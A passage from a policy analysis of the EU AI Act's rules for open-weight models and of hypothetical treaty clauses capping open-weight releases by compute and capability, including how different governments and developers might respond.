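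Moonshot would then need the documentation and a European representative after all. It would also have to evaluate K3, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. It would have to report serious incidents and protect the weights until it published them. Moonshot could still publish the weights if it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

The duties also continue after release. The guidelines treat everything a provider later builds from the same large pre-training run as one model, so K3.1 Pro would count as a later stage of K3 if Moonshot built it that way. Moonshot would have to keep assessing the risks for as long as the model was in use, even though it can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

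If the estimate had been 9 × 10^24 FLOP, Moonshot would have had no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated K3, even if the model's abilities and published weights had been exactly the same.

### The position in December 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaching them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply. The later deadline does not apply to gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released three days after the duties began.

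The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require changes and have a model withdrawn. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one only for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a small laboratory that publishes its models for free still risks a fine of up to €15 million.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July but left the 10^25 threshold and the Article 53 exemption unchanged. It added one rule that comes closer to a release cap, a ban on putting on the market AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. According to the amendment's preamble, the ban covers systems designed to generate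 such material and systems that foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the timetable in 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

For open models, much depends on what counts as reasonable. Under the preamble, developers should consider how people might get around the safeguards "without significant technical modification". This may excuse a developer if users have to retrain the model to misuse it. The preamble also says that the steps a developer must take after misuse is discovered depend on how it released the system, and gives open-source release as an example. The ban is therefore considerably weaker for open weights than it first appears.

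Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but no list seems to have appeared, so outsiders have to estimate which open models qualify. Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and Kimi K3 probably is. Mistral Large 2 uses all of its 123 billion weights for every token, so it crossed the threshold if Mistral trained it on more than about 13.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are below the threshold on the available figures, although private synthetic data could add to gpt-oss-120b's total.

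The Act does not impose full systemic-risk duties on every frontier Chinese model with at least 70 billion weights, although 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, says it does. Training a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for presuming systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, by comparison, has 671 billion weights.

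Mistral committed to the Code in July 2025, and OpenAI and Google, which also publish some open models, signed it. Meta refused, as PPC Land reported. No Chinese developer, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. They may comply by other means. For example, DeepSeek's December policy on when to publish weights looks like something it could offer instead, if it is still in force.

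A separate code on labelling AI-generated content shows a similar split. About 190 organisations, including Meta and Mistral, had signed it by August 2026, but 虎嗅网 reports that no Chinese model developer had. The article suggests that signing up to European rules could bring Chinese firms into conflict with China's own limits on exporting frontier weights.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the most prominent case so far, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). No similar action against DeepSeek, Moonshot or Mistral is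 publicly known, though the August requests may have included them.

The AI Office is small for this job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff as enforcement began. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check providers' compute figures and test results. Without such checks, a developer can avoid the systemic-risk class by understating its compute.

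### What a treaty could borrow

The Act's most useful feature for a treaty is that it combines early notice, based on compute and given before training starts, with a later judgement about capability. A developer that claims its model is an exception has to prove it, can't rely on removable safeguards to do so, and keeps its duties in the meantime. Annex XIII covers efficient models like R1 that a compute threshold misses. A treaty could use all of these provisions and most of the counting rules, though it should probably be stricter about distillation and about small modifications that add up.

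A treaty capping open-weight release would need to replace the Act's moving definition of high-impact capabilities with fixed limits. It would also have to settle disputes before publication, because a finding that a model is too dangerous would come too late once its weights were public. Under the Act, a provider can lose its argument against systemic-risk classification months after launch and only take on more duties.

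The open-source exemption itself is of little use for a release cap. It reasonably reduces paperwork for harmless models, but a treaty requiring a basic check before any release would need some of the test results that the exemption lets developers leave out.

Enforcement is the hardest part to transfer, because the Commission's power comes from control over a market that developers want to sell to. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases to the public. The guidelines include models that a provider uses internally, if they are essential to a service it sells or affect the rights of people in the EU. Chinese developers also have reason to care about Europe, since European companies are adopting their models. Siemens, for example, is building Alibaba's Qwen into its industrial software, according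 to 虎嗅网.

Market access gives the EU much less control over an open-weight model than over a hosted one. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The provider of a hosted model can carry out such an order by cutting off European customers. If the model is open-weight, the provider can take down its own files in Europe, but a company that has already downloaded them can keep using the model without the provider.

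A developer can also stay out of the European market. If it clearly excludes the EU, the guidelines shift the provider's duties to whoever builds the model into a product and sells it there. Meta's Llama 4 licence does not grant people or companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models. Such an exclusion may protect European consumers, but it does not address the danger a release cap is meant to prevent, because criminals ignore licences and can use a model downloaded anywhere to attack European hospitals.

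The Act also doesn't cover everyone who might publish weights. It applies to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude volunteer groups, and the Commission can't fine an anonymous uploader. It exempts AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. A treaty would have to forbid publication wherever the developer is and whether or not it sells anything, and each member government would have to enforce the ban against its own firms and agencies.

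## Combined caps, and which states and developers would accept them

A treaty can limit open releases by both compute and capability, and it can also tie the limit to what a joint project has already built. Each of the four clauses below would apply to everyone in a member state.

- Fixed compute cap: Nobody may publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.
- Fixed capability cap: Nobody may publish the weights of a model that, after hostile fine-tuning by official testers, averages 20 or more steps in AISI's simulated network attack or reaches the agreed limit in biology.
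- Compute trigger: Anyone who wants to publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must first submit it to official testers, and may publish only if it stays below the limits in the fixed capability cap. Smaller models need no test.
- Relative cap: Nobody may publish the weights of a model that scores higher in any dangerous field than the joint project's best model did twelve months earlier.

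The compute trigger adapts the Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Their treaty would require audits of any model above a compute threshold and of its developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The clause above applies the same sequence of threshold, audit and possible pause to publication.

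The fixed compute cap adapts the published training caps into a rule for release. The fixed capability cap resembles the Beijing red lines and fits Özcan and colleagues' view that developers should have to demonstrate a model's safety before releasing it openly. They point out that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The relative cap is hypothetical, since no published treaty draft appears to contain one, and the numbers in all four clauses are also hypothetical.

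The trigger uses the same threshold as the fixed compute cap to show what the tests add. Scholefield and colleagues list published proposals that would start oversight at very different thresholds: 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil), 10^23 (Tolga Bilge), 10^24 (Trager and colleagues) and 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI).

### Five cases

Suppose the joint project's best model averaged 15 of the 32 steps a year ago and averages 30 now, and that a model able to complete 20 steps really is too dangerous to publish. The clauses then have to deal with these models:

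1. A firm uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model on text written by a much larger one. The new model averages 24 steps.
2. A national laboratory trains a general model inefficiently, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It averages 5 steps and is poor at biology.
3. A university uses 10^23 FLOP to train a specialised model on DNA sequences. In skilled hands it would be dangerous.
4. A start-up takes a published model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and averaged 11 steps in its release tests. It adds 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning, and the new version averages 21 steps.
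5. A firm in a non-member state publishes a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP that averages 25 steps.

A perfect rule would allow the weak general model and block the rest.

| Case | Fixed compute cap | Fixed capability cap | Compute trigger | Relative cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | Wrongly allows | Blocks | Wrongly allows, untested | Blocks for about seven months, then wrongly allows |
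| Weak general model | Wrongly blocks | Allows | Allows after testing | Allows |
| Biology model | Wrongly allows | Wrongly allows unless it has a suitable test | Wrongly allows, untested | Depends on the project's own biology models |
| Fine-tuned version | Wrongly allows | Blocks | Wrongly allows, untested | Blocks for about five months, then wrongly allows |
| Non-member's release | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

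The distilled model falls below both compute thresholds because they count only the compute used in its own training. Aguirre's rule would add the compute used to train the larger model and could block the distilled model, if the developer knew that figure. The capability cap blocks the distilled model if testers can elicit the capabilities it learned.

A lower testing trigger would also catch it. Negotiators can set a trigger much lower than a ban, because a model that crosses it only has to be tested. At 5 × 10^23 FLOP, both the distilled model and the fine-tuned version would go to the testers, as long as the treaty counted the original model's training as part of the fine-tuned version's total. The testers' time limits how low the trigger can be set. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was finished 22 days after the model's release, and a team that took that long over each model would get through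 about 17 a year. MIRI counted 50 to 100 models, open and closed, above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and there must be far more now. A handful of teams could perhaps keep up with the open models above 10^24 FLOP, but probably not with all those above 10^22.

The weak general model is the only one in the table that is wrongly refused release. The fixed compute cap would deny people a model that might be useful in their own language, without hindering attackers. The compute trigger would allow its release after a few weeks' delay, which is the best argument for adding tests to a compute threshold.

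Biology models are usually too small to reach a compute threshold meant for chatbots. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, therefore set a lower threshold for them. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The order required only reports, but a ban at the lower threshold would block a lot of ordinary research. Evo 2, an open DNA model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That is 22 times the order's biological threshold but less than a quarter of 10^25.

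A low biological threshold therefore works better as a trigger for tests designed for biology models. A model that processes only DNA can't answer questions in English, so it would score zero on the question sets that developers use for language models, and a capability cap based on those sets would allow its release. The relative cap has the same problem, and it also depends on what the joint project has built. If the project has never built a specialised biology model, its record may be so low that the clause blocks harmless research tools. If it built a dangerous one more than a year ago, the clause lets everyone else publish an equivalent model.

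The testers who cleared the original model should have fine-tuned it themselves. If they had done so as skilfully as the start-up did, they would have measured about 21 steps and refused the release. Blocking the start-up's version still helps, because most attackers lack the skill to repeat the work, but a treaty body can't test every altered copy. Hugging Face already hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. The treaty body would have to test the originals thoroughly and save later checks for versions whose makers advertise, or should have noticed, a large gain in a dangerous field. Penalties should allow for accidents, since well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards without noticing.

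None of the clauses binds a non-member state. Under a plan by Trager and colleagues, which Scholefield and colleagues review, an international body would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would put pressure on the government that allowed the release, but it would do nothing about copies of the released model. The fixed caps would still stop firms in member states from publishing models weaker than that one. The relative cap would not loosen in response because it is tied to the joint project, whereas a cap based on the best open model would loosen each time an outsider released a stronger one.

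### How a relative cap moves

If S(t) is the joint project's best score in month t, a developer may publish a model with score M only if

M ≤ S(t − 12)

In the example, the project's score rose by 15 steps in a year, or 1.25 a month. The cap follows a year behind, so it starts at 15, passes 20 after four months and reaches 30 after twelve. The clause delays each level of ability by a year and then allows it, regardless of how dangerous it is.

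A pause makes this worse. Suppose the project stops at 30 steps because its scientists are worried about going further. The cap keeps rising for another year, until outside firms are allowed to publish models as capable as the project's best. A treaty could avoid this by basing the gap between the cap and the project's best model on score instead of time, such as by limiting releases to 60% of the project's best score. The cap would then stay at 18 steps during the pause. On a test with 32 steps, the cap could never exceed 19.2, so it would become fixed as the project approached the maximum score. Negotiators would also have to choose a new percentage whenever testers moved to a harder test.

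Combining the relative cap with a red line L is simpler:

M < L and M ≤ S(t − 12)

If L is 20 steps, the cap rises from 15 to 20 steps over four months and then stays there. Defenders with access to the project's models get a year's warning of each new ability below the red line, and nobody may publish anything above that line.

If the joint project were only as good as today's closed laboratories, a twelve-month rule would noticeably lengthen the lag in cyber ability, adding five to eight months to the four to seven that AISI estimated in July. If the project were well ahead of those laboratories, as its supporters intend, the rule might hardly restrict anyone at first.

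### Who decides

The joint project is the obvious choice to test outside models, since it would have the best testers and the strongest models to compare against. But it would also be judging its rivals. If it sells access to its models, free downloads compete with it, and even if it doesn't, its budget depends on member governments believing it is well ahead. Under the relative cap, it would also supply the score that outside models are compared with, so it could block a model that averages 14 by reporting last year's score as 12 instead of 15.

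People in the American debate have been quick to suspect this sort of motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model laboratories could benefit from greater scrutiny of open-model ones, and that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say this could amount to regulatory capture. A refusal signed by the joint project would invite the same charge, even if the tests were fair.

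An independent panel would be more credible. Scholefield and colleagues review a division of labour in which accredited private auditors run routine benchmark tests, while public bodies with security clearances run the tests that need access to the weights. They also report that a national safety institute may be able to run its most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to recognise each other's results. Each institute would then be judging its own country's firms, where leniency is most likely. In 2025 China also had no single official institute to join such a network, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work. A joint test site would reduce both problems.

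The voting rule also matters. Suppose an American and a Chinese team test each model independently, and each wrongly refuses 10% of harmless models and wrongly clears 20% of dangerous ones.

| Rule | Harmless models wrongly refused | Dangerous models wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One team decides | 10% | 20% |
| Both teams must approve | 19% | 4% |
| Either team's approval is enough | 1% | 36% |

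Because nobody can recall published weights, requiring both approvals seems worth the extra refusals. The actual gain would be smaller than the one in the table, since teams that use similar tests tend to miss the same things. The rule also lets each government veto releases by the other's firms, unless a refusal must be based on a result that a neutral team can reproduce.

Appeals would correct some wrong refusals. The nearest precedent is the American export order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate and argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capability in question. Makers of open models would raise the same objection to a treaty body's refusal, so the treaty should state in advance whether it is a valid ground for appeal.

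An appeal over open weights, unlike one over a hosted model, has to be settled before release, because afterward the ruling would make no difference. The body hearing it therefore needs a deadline of a few weeks, and a developer with new test results should get a fresh hearing. Objections to an approval also have to come before publication, so the developer has to wait a short time after the approval to release the weights.

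Under automatic rules, nobody would decide individual cases. If the treaty set the limit at 20 steps, a model that averaged 21 would stay private, and lobbying the panel would be pointless. Developers would also know the rule before they spent money on training. But the arguments would move to an earlier stage, when governments choose the tests and counting rules, and nobody could correct an odd result such as the wrong refusal of the weak general model.

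A mixture is probably better. The treaty could automatically allow models below 12 steps, automatically refuse those at 20 or more, and send the rest to the panel, along with any model the standard tests don't fit. Of the four models from member states, only the biology model would need a judgement. The treaty would still have to assign the burden of proof in the middle band. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about this between Luca Righetti, who looks for tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous, and Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to give "affirmative evidence of safety". For open weights, the developer should have to show only that the model stays under the limit after hostile fine-tuning, since nobody can yet prove that a model is safe in general.

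### China's government and developers

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the proposal as China's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to national security and to competition with Washington. The Commerce Ministry said in an official question-and-answer statement the same day that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.

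The ministry was much more relaxed about open release. It said the government encourages open source and that openly publishing AI technology would qualify for measures such as automatic licences, which are approved more or less on filing. The draft would exempt technology already in the public domain and wouldn't cover foreign customers who use a Chinese model through an API or an app. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

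Under these rules, a Chinese firm might need a full licence to install a restricted model for one foreign customer but only an automatic one to release the same weights to the whole world, which is odd if the goal is to prevent misuse. The draft seems designed more for commercial control than for stopping dangerous users, except where it bans a technology outright. The ministry's answers leave unclear whether the ban would cover a general model that happens to be good at writing malicious code.

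Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register listed technology before they transfer it. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, have completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. So Beijing already has a procedure that releases have to go through. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing isn't shutting off the outflow but "is making clear that it can".

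China has considered going further. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) recounts a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign use of their strongest models. The most drastic option was to forbid public release. Introducing its later piece, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS calls the October draft a potential shift in China's long embrace of open weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see the government moving towards free release of basic models, security review for frontier models, and domestic use only for the most sensitive. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) tempers these predictions by pointing out that observers have forecast a forced turn to closed models since January 2025, but Chinese developers have kept releasing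 open ones.

China would give up more than the United States under any of the four clauses. Cheung and Wang call its support for open weights a deliberate response to a shortage of computing power. Leading Chinese AI founders say this shortage leaves China roughly two years behind the United States. A firm short of chips presumably gains a good deal when foreign users run its models on their own machines. Open models also give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their products for. Even Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, now publishes the weights of some of its flagship models, according to Stanford HAI.

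Of the four clauses, the fixed capability cap is the closest to what Beijing is already drafting. The October proposals define most of the listed technologies by specific technical indicators. They single out malicious code and, in a separate biomedical list, technology involving pathogens. The Commerce Ministry also said that China wants to work with other countries on the risks of AI proliferation and loss of control, on the basis of mutual respect and equality. A fixed compute cap at 10^25 FLOP would probably have blocked the release of Kimi K3, so China seems unlikely to agree to one. It might accept a relative cap if it had an equal share in the joint project, because otherwise a foreign body would decide how far behind Chinese releases had to stay.

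Chinese developers have shown their views mostly through their actions. Z.AI helped write the framework with red and yellow zones, and DeepSeek drafted a policy under which it would keep some weights private. Both actions suggest that these developers would accept a capability test, preferably one that the company or its own government runs, but accepting foreign inspectors would be a much bigger concession.

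### American firms and officials

Kimi K3's debut in July 2026 set off an argument in Washington about Chinese open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the administration considered measures including sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation. Google and OpenAI were among the dozens of companies that signed a letter urging the administration not to restrict open weights. The letter, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces, compares open models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. OpenAI's signature is a little surprising, since Axios had grouped it with Anthropic on the other side five days earlier.

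Anthropic didn't sign. In its July statement, Amodei wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thinks the tests should determine whether open models pose more risk.

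This is close to the compute trigger, or to a capability cap with a cheap first filter, and it rules out the fixed compute cap, which decides the question in advance. Amodei also says testing would have to be global to be effective, so "even the CCP would need to be on board", and he thinks this may be possible because limiting AI-made biological weapons is in China's interest too. But in the same statement he calls for keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Chinese negotiators would probably object to both, and might ask for concessions on chips in return for accepting a release cap.

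Amodei disagrees with the letter most sharply about defence. He rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He says biology is the most likely exception, because preparing a defence against a pandemic virus takes years even in the best case. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if its open competitors faced refusals, so its motives deserve some suspicion. But its argument about biology doesn't depend on its motives, and the letter's signatories could accept the same tests if they are confident of the results.

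American officials mostly object to where open-weight models come from. Just Security says the administration favours open models from American companies and is concerned about Chinese ones. Truth on the Market quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warning that "open source is not open season on American IP". In *America's NIMBY Problem with China*, Sobolik quotes Michael Kratsios accusing a Chinese company, which Sobolik identifies as Moonshot, of a "large-scale, covert" operation to steal technology from Anthropic.

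A treaty can't single out one member's firms, so the United States would have to accept a limit on American open models as well. It would give up little at present, because its best open model, Amazon's Ergo, trails the best Chinese one. The limit would still face domestic opposition. A Brookings article calls policies that impede domestic open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to American leadership in AI. The administration might find a treaty more attractive if the compute count included distillation, since that would mainly affect the Chinese laboratories it accuses of the practice. China would resist the rule for the same reason.

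### States that rely on open models

For most other governments, open weights are a way to avoid depending on a foreign company's servers. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of the projects are building language models, and 40 of those disclose how. Nineteen start from an existing open model, 17 build from scratch, and 4 do both, so 23 need somebody else's weights for at least part of their work.

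The June export order, which would not have stopped a downloaded model, gave these governments a good reason to worry about hosted ones. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan writes that investing in domestic open-weight capabilities is increasingly a question of economic sovereignty. He reports that three providers handle about 88% of American enterprises' production use of AI through APIs. The concern is real, though Kostanyan has a commercial interest in it because he works for Reflection, which develops open models.

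Open weights don't make a country fully independent either. The Centre for Future Generations warns that a Europe that adopts Chinese open models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". Lawfare compares China's open models to its telecoms exports twenty years ago, and notes that Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over a network it could no longer do without. A government can keep a model it has downloaded, but it relies on the developer for the next one, and the October draft showed that Beijing can stop that supply without a treaty.

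These states would lose most from a fixed cap. They could keep every model already published, but as closed models improved, the best one they could run themselves would fall further behind. A relative cap would suit them better because the limit would keep rising. The rising limit also makes a relative cap dangerous, and a red line would restrict how far it could rise. A compute trigger with tests would affect them little as long as most of the models they use pass.

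Governments asked to accept a fixed limit will want something in return. Villalobos and Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggest market access and a share of the benefits as inducements to join a treaty on AI. The most useful benefit would be guaranteed access to the joint project's hosted models, which no single government could switch off. The project could run and guard copies in several regions, so that a dispute with Washington or Beijing wouldn't end the service. China is already making a competing offer. Its Commerce Ministry promises easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing proposed. If the treaty offers less than that, some governments may stay out, and developers could then avoid the cap by publishing from their territory.
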